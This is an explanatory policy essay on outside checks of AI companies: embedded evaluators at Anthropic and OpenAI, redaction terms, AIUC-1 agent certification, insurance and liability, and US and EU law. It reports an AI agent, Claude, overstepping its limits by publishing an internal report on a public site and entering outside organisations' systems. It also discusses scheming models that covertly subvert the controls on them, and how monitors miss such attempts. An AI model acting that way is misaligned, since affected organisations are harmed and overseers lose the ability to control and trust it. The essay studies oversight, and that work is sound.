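Evaluators need to draw their own random sample of rollouts, because excerpts selected by the developer can't be used to estimate how much misbehaviour the monitors missed. In a hypothetical run of a million rollouts, the monitors flag 40 for misbehaviour. The evaluators read 5,000 of the others, picked at random, and find two more cases. Their best estimate for the whole run is then about 400 unrecorded cases, ten times the number on record, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 50 and 1,400. Even if they had found none, there could still be up to about 600. These estimates assume that the evaluators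 recognise misbehaviour when they see it.

Apollo Research would begin with what the developer asserts. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the company proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's own safety claims. Its main concern is scheming, in which an AI model covertly works towards goals that its developers didn't intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows this to attempts by a model to subvert the methods that align and control it or its successors, and lists four claims a developer must be able to make with confidence:

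1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
2. Strong evaluations, including deliberate attempts to provoke the model, suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally.
4. The developer would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The third claim depends on the fourth. If a model can plan an attempt without leaving readable reasoning, a search that finds no attempts is weak evidence that none took place.

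Working from claims gives evaluators a definite question to answer and makes it hard for a company to stay vague about what it believes. But evaluators may never look at a danger that no claim mentions. Claude's attempt to publish an internal report on a public site was careless but hardly subversive, so all four claims could still have been true. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria. Charnock and colleagues hope that embedded evaluators will eventually look for "unknown unknowns".

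### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI too. Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also signalled support in general terms. The White House accord, which included a step on outside auditors, followed later that month.

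Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов's report on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues working on alignment, and compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partial, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and was not sent by a regulator.

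METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic gave up the right to block them but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing the redacted material.

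OpenAI followed on 16 November with plans to work with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months to test the four claims about subversion. METR will assess the large training run and has preliminarily agreed with OpenAI on another test of the company's monitors. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. The fourth is Transluce, a research organisation. Under the terms in OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), all four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

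The table includes two pieces of work that METR did for Anthropic on other terms, because they show how quickly the terms have changed.

| Arrangement | Who, and for how long | What the evaluators see | What the company can do to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report | Three authors, a fairly light review | The internal risk report and nothing else | Veto it or redact any part |
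| METR's study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, 11 weeks | Internal data and about 15 interviews with staff | Redact any non-public information |
| METR's team at Anthropic, announced in October | Six people, with no fixed end | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Require redactions in narrow, agreed categories, with no veto |
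| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Ask for redactions or delay, and decline to confirm what staff said |
| METR at OpenAI | A first phase on one training run | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from that run | Redact confidential information or ask for delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of researchers | The inner workings of models during training | Redact confidential information or ask for delay |

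The review in the first row came out in October, after Anthropic had announced the new terms, but METR had agreed to it earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have stopped publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

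Anthropic had weaker formal powers over the study in the second row, yet it redacted far more, probably because METR had seen more. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from a single document, Anthropic's own account of its risks. For the study, METR reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence for their conclusions, but a larger share of that evidence is material the company won't let them publish.

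METR softened the effect by listing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it adds that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to leave out. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, but not whether the missing evidence would have persuaded anyone else. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second group of experts might well have read it differently.

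Apollo Research's agreement has an unusual restriction that lets its evaluators talk to OpenAI's researchers but not publish what they learn from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it in some other way. The rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's guess or joke presented as fact. It may also keep the most useful kind of information out of the report, such as a researcher's remark that nobody reads a certain monitor's alerts. Apollo Research can at least tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI also can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

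### How deep the access goes

On 18 September, before any of the new terms were public, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that sets out a standard for such agreements. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. All signed in a personal capacity, but some others work for METR and Transluce and had an interest in good terms for their employers.

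The letter asks for evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, as far as the evaluation requires, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties. This includes the systems, data, tools and rooms that senior internal risk assessors use, and candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Anthropic's terms for METR come close to this. OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

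On 12 September Altman promised employee-level access, and Mowshowitz concludes that the November agreements don't provide it. He is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, and he thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord. But OpenAI cited the accord and left out Altman's promise, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company is retreating from that promise. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so a later one could still deliver what Altman promised. Mowshowitz also reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

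Apollo Research had argued in September that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. In November it accepted "scoped rules of access" and called the project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations, which seems accurate. A limited scope has some merit, because six people with four months may learn more by testing four claims than by exploring a large company freely. The danger is that OpenAI sets the limits, and it misjudged where to set them in its own monitoring. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which is a sensible place to begin but leaves out every other run.

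Evaluators need more than access. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on real decisions. METR has six people at Anthropic, whose agents made more than a billion decisions in August, or over 160 million for each evaluator. They will have to review a sample, and they will probably have to use AI to do much of the reading, as they did at OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, said of the agreement that the evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter alongside access.

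The Forum's letter rules out evaluators that a frontier developer owns or governs, that do other significant business with it, or whose payment depends on what they find. METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic's research, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. This saved money but may have breached Ghanem and Al-Bander's condition that a checker shouldn't rely on AI from the family it is checking. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings, which they will use to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public will have to rely on the other three for an independent verdict on OpenAI.

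The letter also calls for companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them say where they disagree. OpenAI does better on this, with four evaluators to Anthropic's one embedded team. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's models, but with less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. For now, if METR misjudges something at Anthropic, no other evaluator has comparable access with which to notice the mistake.

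The signatories also want protection from retaliation, including reasonable protection from lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Refusing payment protects METR's budget to some extent, but not its access. Both companies let evaluators in voluntarily, and Amodei himself described Anthropic's commitment as unilateral. Under the October terms, a company couldn't withdraw a report it disliked from publication, but it could decline to renew the arrangement. Apollo Research's pilot will end after four months unless OpenAI chooses to extend it.

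Neither the letter nor the agreements guarantee that anyone will act on a finding. The Forum asks for prompt and unfiltered contact between evaluators and the company's board. Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to be accountable for the response, and serious or unresolved concerns to go to the board or another oversight body. They also want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and the developer to publish a plan saying which recommendations it will adopt. This would let readers see when a company had ignored a warning, which even a candid report can't show when it is published.

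### Why the companies set limits

Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a developer's systems and what the developer understands. It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is embedded evaluators, who can read material the public can't. The same two concerns also apply when the evaluators want to publish.

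Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators on site are a greater risk to trade secrets than remote ones, because they will come across sensitive information by accident. An evaluator who is checking a monitor, for example, may overhear the plan for the next model. They suggest vetting the evaluators, supervising them, keeping them apart from unrelated work, restricting what they can take away and making them wait before joining a competitor. Some of these precautions have few drawbacks. Supervision and separation have larger ones than they seem to, because an employee may not speak candidly in front of a supervisor, and evaluators who see only the work considered relevant will miss problems elsewhere.

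Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two such incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

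Security concerns are a stronger argument against remote access than against embedded evaluators. A developer could reasonably hesitate to send its most valuable files to an organisation of METR's size, but evaluators who use the developer's laptops in its offices don't need to hold the files themselves. Charnock and colleagues count stronger physical security among the main benefits of working on site.

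Developers also worry that evaluators will uncover improprieties that damage their reputation or expose them to legal action. Charnock and colleagues would address this partly with clear procedures for publication and court-ordered disclosure. For the public, though, the chance of uncovering improprieties is a large part of the reason to have evaluators. A company is entitled to correct factual errors before publication, and Brundage and colleagues would give it a structured opportunity to do so, but it has a much weaker claim to suppress accurate findings.

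Redactions that protect trade secrets are harder to judge because the companies' safety argument and their commercial interest both favor them. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If a method for speeding up research leaked, rivals might adopt it, making the race more dangerous, and Anthropic would lose an advantage. A reader can't tell which consideration decided any particular redaction, and even the Forum's letter would let a company redact material to protect critical intellectual property interests. METR's right under the October terms to say whether a redaction was justified therefore matters more than it may seem, because METR knows what was redacted.

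On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about METR's study and asked about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company would not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that withholding this material makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

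Like the clinic, the members of the committee have an expert's conclusion and must decide how far to trust the expert. This is still better than having to trust Anthropic alone, since METR had less reason to flatter the company and could say that evidence was missing. But the public gets only one expert reading of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues had suggested a way to add another, which was to publish a redacted version and give the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. White's letter praises Anthropic's work with the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, but doesn't offer to show the institute the unredacted report.

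## The case for certificates, insurance and liability

Customers can refuse to buy from a vendor whose evidence they doubt, and insurers can refuse cover, without waiting for a new law. A parliamentary committee, by contrast, couldn't make Anthropic hand over METR's full report. The hope is that buyers, insurers and courts will create demand for outside checks faster than regulators can. Such checks could also reach agents that embedded evaluators never see. For example, METR's team at Anthropic won't check which records a clinic's appointment agent can open.

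### From a loss to a demand for proof

The process begins with a loss. Suppose the clinic's agent emails test results to the wrong patients. The affected patients can claim against the clinic, which may try to recover the money from the vendor, which may blame the developer. Who bears the loss depends on the law and their contracts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and rejected its argument that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's answers. The award was under a thousand dollars and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but it gave operators a reason not to count on blaming the software.

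An insurer then decides whether to take on the risk, and at what price. The premium has to cover at least the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its average size. A hypothetical clinic with a 2% chance each year of a $500,000 claim has an expected loss of $10,000 a year. If an outside check halved that chance, the insurer could charge up to $5,000 less. That wouldn't pay for much of an expert's time, but a vendor with 200 such clinics as customers could weigh the cost of one assessment against savings of up to $1 million a year. Checking the vendor's product once therefore makes more financial sense than checking each clinic's setup.

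Insurers can also exclude a risk they don't want to price. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that let insurers exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. According to the Financial Times' *Big Four Firms Race to Develop Audits for AI Products* (2025), however, some insurers had begun to cover losses from malfunctioning AI tools such as customer service chatbots. Exclusions can also create demand for checks, because a clinic that must bear the loss itself has more reason to question the vendor.

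Next, the insurer or the buyer asks for proof. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) reports that large companies increasingly ask about AI governance when they choose vendors. Schellman is an American audit firm that sells such proof, so its report alone is weak evidence of how many buyers ask for it. Finally, with a published standard and a qualified assessor, each buyer doesn't have to invent its own test.

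Assessors are eager to supply this proof. Alkan (2026) reports that Deloitte, EY and PwC told the Financial Times they were preparing AI assurance services, and that Germany's audit standard-setter has issued PS 861, a standard for auditing AI systems. Alkan also cites a survey by Grant Thornton, another accountancy firm, in which 78% of nearly 1,000 senior American business leaders lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. Grant Thornton advises companies on such problems, and its survey measured confidence, not how many would fail. The result does suggest that few of them had felt much pressure to prepare.

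### What AIUC-1 tests

The most developed certificate for agent products is AIUC-1. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-funded startup, launched it in 2025, according to the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Companies including JP Morgan, Salesforce and Oracle belong to the consortium behind it, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author is also a member. Banks that buy agents and software companies that sell them want different things from a standard, so having both in the consortium may have kept AIUC-1 from suiting only the sellers.

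Schellman says certification takes about four to eight weeks. The company first chooses which agents to submit. AIUC gathers the company's policies, technical documents and test procedures, looks for gaps and helps the company close them. AIUC then attacks the agent using methods such as prompt injection and attempts to extract data or trigger unsafe tool calls. Finally, an accredited auditor examines the evidence on the company's controls, and AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate. Sensiba, an accountancy firm with provisional accreditation for this work, adds that a written policy isn't always enough, because the auditor must look at production code, configuration and logs.

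An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, a vendor of AI customer service agents. The technical tests recur at least every three months.

The full text of the July 2026 release accompanies AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The text separates what a company should do from what it may do, which shows what AIUC treats as essential, although the requirements that apply also depend on the agent.

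| Subject | What the company should have | What is optional |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | A list of approved tools, caps on rates and transactions, a record of every call, and outside tests each quarter | Human approval of sensitive actions |
| Logs | Inputs, processing steps and outputs, stored with access controls | The agent's full chain of actions, and protection that reveals tampering |
| Human intervention | Response plans for breaches and harmful outputs, with named people in charge | Flagging risky outputs for review, and a way for users to pause or stop the agent |
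| Help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | Test results from the model's developer | The company's own detection and monitoring |

Making human approval optional is defensible, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers refused. It is harder to justify making it optional to give users a way to stop an agent. The response plans may include freezing the system, but that helps only after the company has noticed the problem.

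For tool calls, the standard requires an outsider to test every quarter whether the agent can be made to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or exceed its intended scope. This would meet much of the clinic's need for somebody to plant dangerous actions and count how many are missed. For the gravest misuse, though, the evidence comes from the developer's own tests. A certified vendor therefore passes on any mistakes the developer made, and the vendor's auditor is badly placed to find them.

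### SOC 2 and the ISO standards

Even if an agent resists every injected instruction, the vendor's staff might share one password to the customer database. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, oversees SOC 2, an older kind of examination that deals with such weaknesses. A licensed accountant assesses a company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Zeltser notes that SOC 2 doesn't cover the agent-specific risks that AIUC-1 targets.

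The AICPA and AIUC now offer a SOC 2 examination together with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly retesting, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. Both have an interest in that description, since accountants earn fees from SOC 2 examinations and AIUC sells the certificate. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance services, and considers the offering a promising step.

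The AICPA is also adding AI to SOC 2. Its October 2026 draft introduces points on prompt manipulation, data poisoning, model monitoring and automated decisions. Accountants can comment until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies could adopt them earlier. AIUC updates its standard quarterly. Private bodies can therefore set standards quickly, but much of AIUC's speed comes from being a young company that needs fewer people to agree.

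ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and processes. A vendor can meet it without anyone having tested its agents by attacking them. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against that standard, including the competence of their auditors. BSI, Britain's national standards body, published ISO/IEC 42006 to guard against a "wild west" of unchecked audit providers (BSI, 2025).

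AIUC-1 has no comparable outside control over its assessors, because AIUC accredits them itself. BSI has several interests here, since it publishes standards, sells certification to ISO/IEC 42001 and, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, also audits operational controls for AIUC-1.

### What a certificate leaves open

AIUC told the FSB that certification ordinarily shows conformity with specified criteria and shouldn't imply a guarantee of safety. It also asked the FSB to warn banks that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that their own use of an agent is properly configured. These statements are fairly credible because AIUC, which discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance, is limiting the value of its own product.

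Sellers can overstate what AIUC-1 certification shows. Fieldguide (2026), which makes agents for audit firms, announced that certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely", which goes well beyond AIUC's own account. Other companies advertise being the first in their field to be certified, as the accounting software company BlackLine did in November, according to *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). These announcements are evidence that vendors expect a certificate to help them sell, as the argument from buyer demand predicts, but not that certified agents cause less harm.

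Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 contains no definition of an AI agent. Vendors therefore settle that question for themselves, and they also choose which of their products, with which tools and data flows, to put forward for certification. The vendor also picks its auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which configuration the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

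The clinic would need to do more, because a certificate can become outdated. Suppose the vendor had its agent certified with access to an appointment calendar, and the clinic then connected it to the full patient records. AIUC lists new data sources, tools and permissions among the changes that call for reassessment, so the certificate would no longer describe what the clinic was running. The vendor can cause the same problem by switching to another model just after a quarterly test. Under AIUC-1, the vendor should test and approve such a change internally first, but up to three months could pass before an outsider tested the new version.

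### When the seller of the insurance writes the standard

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser considers the incentives this creates the most important question about the scheme, and compares the arrangement to credit ratings, which the rated company pays for. Zeltser partly blames that payment model for the overly generous ratings that agencies gave in the years before the 2008 crash.

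Helping companies prepare for the tests creates another conflict of interest. Desai warns that if an evaluator "helped design the controls under review, its objectivity deserves scrutiny". Desai was writing about firms that assess the makers of frontier models, but according to Schellman, AIUC helps a company develop its missing safeguards and then tests them. Schellman acts only as an assessor, so the audit is separate from this help. But AIUC also runs the test attacks on the agent, which are harder to satisfy with documents.

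AIUC's founders reply that the insurance corrects the incentive, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. According to the notes to *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with co-founder Rajiv Dattani, cover through the insurance market Lloyd's of London gives the tester "skin in the game". Bearing those losses would make AIUC different from the rating agencies, which didn't have to repay investors when highly rated bonds failed.

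How much it helps depends on AIUC's share of each claim. According to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, AIUC isn't a licensed insurer and underwrites with Beazley, which is. As a hypothetical example, if AIUC earned $50,000 from certifying a company with a 2% yearly chance of a $1 million claim, and bore a tenth of any payout, its expected loss would be $2,000 a year, or $20,000 if it bore the whole payout. Both are less than the fee. AIUC would pay no claims for a company that took the certificate without the insurance.

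The calculation leaves out reputation. A series of expensive claims could lead the insurer to withdraw, and AIUC would then lose the business that sets it apart from other testers. That is a serious threat to a young company, but it takes effect slowly, and only after customers have suffered losses. Publishing how often certified agents lead to claims, and how the partners split them, would let buyers judge the founders' argument.

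### Harm to people outside the contract

Buyers ask for checks that protect themselves. The organisations whose systems Claude entered in July had bought nothing from the testers and couldn't have asked for a certificate. AIUC-1 gives such outsiders some protection by limiting an agent to approved services and authorised actions. But its response plans for harmful and false outputs deal with harm to customers, and the company itself writes the list of additional risks to be tested each quarter.

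Liability is the usual answer to this problem. If an operator has to compensate anyone its agent harms, its insurer has to consider harm to strangers too. But the insurer bears the loss only if the victim discovers the harm, traces it to the agent and, in many cases, proves that somebody was careless. If Anthropic had not searched its own records for the July incidents, some of the affected organisations might never have known whom to blame.

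A certificate could even make the victim's case harder, because the company could present it in court as evidence of reasonable care. The victim might answer that the certified setup wasn't the one that caused the harm. The logs that AIUC-1 requires should help victims show this, if their lawsuit gets far enough to force the company to disclose them.

### Losses that are too new or too large

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and agents have little history. If an insurer had covered 100 clinics for a year without a claim, the true yearly chance of a claim could plausibly be as high as 3%. At $500,000 a claim, the expected loss would be anywhere from almost nothing to $15,000 per clinic a year, so a discount for certified agents would be a guess. AIUC has asked the FSB to encourage a common way of classifying AI incidents and near misses, which would give insurers more usable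 data.

An insurer can start before it has complete data by charging high premiums and setting low limits on payouts, then adjust both as claims arrive. Quarterly tests also provide failure rates long before courts issue judgments. But it is hard to estimate losses from a failure rate, since an agent that fails 5% of injection tests may cause no loss for years if nobody attacks it. If the developer replaces the model every few months, part of the claims history will also come from models no longer in use.

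Shared models can cause many claims at once, a problem that better data won't solve. An insurer might cover 1,000 clinics, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $500,000 claim. If the failures are independent, it can expect about 20 claims a year, costing $10 million, and will very rarely see more than 35. If all the clinics use one agent and a single fault affects them together, the expected yearly cost is still $10 million, but the insurer faces, on average, one $500 million bill every 50 years and no claims in the other 49. AIUC raised this danger with the FSB, recommending that authorities track how many institutions depend on a common model or agent platform. Having the same tester certify every vendor could add to the problem, and AIUC concedes that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence".

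Insurers limit how much they will pay. If courts put the $500 million on a vendor with $10 million of cover and $20 million of its own, the clinics and patients would be left with $470 million in losses. Neither the vendor nor its insurer would have a financial reason to prevent damage beyond the $30 million they could lose together. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model would be even harder to insure, and AIUC-1 relies on the developer's own test results for that risk.

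Industries can share some losses that no single insurer would accept. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and, after a large accident, contribute to a common pool, while the law caps their total liability. This gives victims a source of money and each operator some reason to care about safety at the others' plants. But Congress created the scheme by statute in 1957, and operators did not build it in response to customer demand.

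## The case for outside checks required by law

Supporters of mandatory outside checks want AI companies to face an obligation as binding as the one Congress placed on nuclear operators. Companies would have to admit independent examiners and give them what they need, or pay a penalty.

One reason to require outside checks by law is that a developer can withdraw access it granted voluntarily, or not renew it, as OpenAI could when Apollo Research's pilot ends. Evaluators who hope for another invitation have an incentive to soften a report even if nobody asks them to. A legal duty to admit evaluators would remove some of this pressure, but not all of it if the developer still chose whom to hire.

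Voluntary checks also allow the least careful company to decline. A developer gains most from inviting evaluators when it expects them to find little, so one with something to hide does better by refusing. Because checks take staff time and may delay a release, a company that accepts them alone gives its rivals a lead. A law would impose the burden on all of them at once.

Finally, an agent may harm people who have no contract with anyone involved, as with the organisations whose systems Claude entered in July. Voluntary schemes offer no good way to protect them. A law can, but only from the harms it covers, and the leading American proposals focus on catastrophes.

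### Cost, ageing rules, expertise and China

Legislators usually exempt small companies from audit requirements because an audit that OpenAI could easily afford could ruin a startup. In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, with cosponsors from both parties. The online analysis *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the bill's duties increase with the developer's size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to publish a report on it and report serious incidents. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a yearly outside audit. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier.

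These thresholds largely answer the objection about cost, since a company that has spent $1 billion can afford an auditor. But they also exclude most vendors that build agents on someone else's model, including the one that supplied the clinic.

Rules can also go out of date faster than legislators can amend them. The European Union postponed its main rules for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready. One solution is to put a broad duty in the statute and leave the methods to people who can revise them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to explain how its tests will keep pace with new models, and would lose its licence if the tests became obsolete.

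The bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending could also become outdated, however, because officials could raise them but not lower them. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, some of those models would fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend it to cover them.

Critics also doubt that governments have enough expertise. In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats called the Trump administration's oversight of frontier models unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Their criticism supports the objection, though the senators asked for clearer oversight. Licensing private verifiers would let a government use outside expertise it lacks. Officials would still have to tell good verifiers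 from poor ones, but that is easier than testing every model themselves.

NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, attacked an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act for its "aggressive auditing regime" and the risk to trade secrets, ArcaMax reports. The Act would let developers require auditors to work on their premises and restrict their note-taking and copying of documents. Anthropic and OpenAI already give outside evaluators access on broadly similar terms, which suggests the risk is tolerable, at least when developers choose the evaluators.

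The objection with the most political influence is that checks would help China overtake the United States. In May President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI testing, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said. In a PBS News interview, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), Warner replied that the country can have stronger safety without losing the race.

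How much outside checks would slow a developer depends on the kind of check. A yearly audit can happen while the developer keeps working, so it costs money but causes little delay. A review before each release could cause some delay, and a power to block releases could cause a great deal of it. Checks might even protect the American lead in AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would examine safety plans that must cover the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A rival that stole the weights would get the model without having to develop it.

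### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is law, but its rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts a system on the market. For an agent, the provider is often the vendor rather than the developer of the underlying model.

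Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace dangerous situations and monitor how it works. The provider and the operator must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Authorities can ask to see them, but nobody outside the companies has to read them routinely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it. Operators must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action, and a provider could formally comply with Article 14 with overseers who approve almost everything, as Anthropic's testers did.

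People still disagree about how closely anyone must watch an agent. In *Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, Henri Sirkkavaara argues for evidence about each action. An agent might have permission to read, export and delete data, and each action could look harmless even though the sequence amounts to theft. Remy Wehrung replies that people should first ask why the agent was given all three permissions. Both points seem right, because a design review can remove unnecessary permissions, but only a log can show how the agent used the rest. Sirkkavaara has an interest in the answer because he promotes his own open-source tool for keeping such records.

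Article 43 determines who must assess a system before it goes on sale. An outside assessor is usually a notified body, an organisation designated by a national authority for this work.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| AI for hiring, credit scoring, education and most other uses listed in the Act | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies recognised standards; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
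| AI in medical devices, lifts and other products with their own safety laws | Generally an outside body, under the product's own law | 2 August 2028 |

An agent that rejects job applicants could go on sale after only its vendor had assessed it. The vendor would still have to document its work and could face inspection later, but no outsider would have to agree with its assessment before the sale.

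Many agents don't count as high-risk. The clinic's agent probably wouldn't have these duties if it only booked appointments, but it would probably be high-risk if it also ranked emergency patients by urgency. General coding agents aren't on the high-risk list, although they can do serious damage.

A separate part of the Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. The Act doesn't require outsiders to carry out these tests. However, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, calls for qualified independent evaluators, as well as the developer's own staff, to test these models for risks including loss of control.

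The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. This second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help new ones get started. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta declined and has to show its compliance some other way.

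### What American law requires

No comparable federal statute exists in the United States. On 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after cancelling the earlier signing, Trump signed an executive order under which developers may let the government test their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order*, reports that participation is voluntary and that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) leads the process of deciding which models qualify. The White House emphasised that it was not overseeing all new models and said the purpose was to protect critical infrastructure and the government's own defences against cyberattack.

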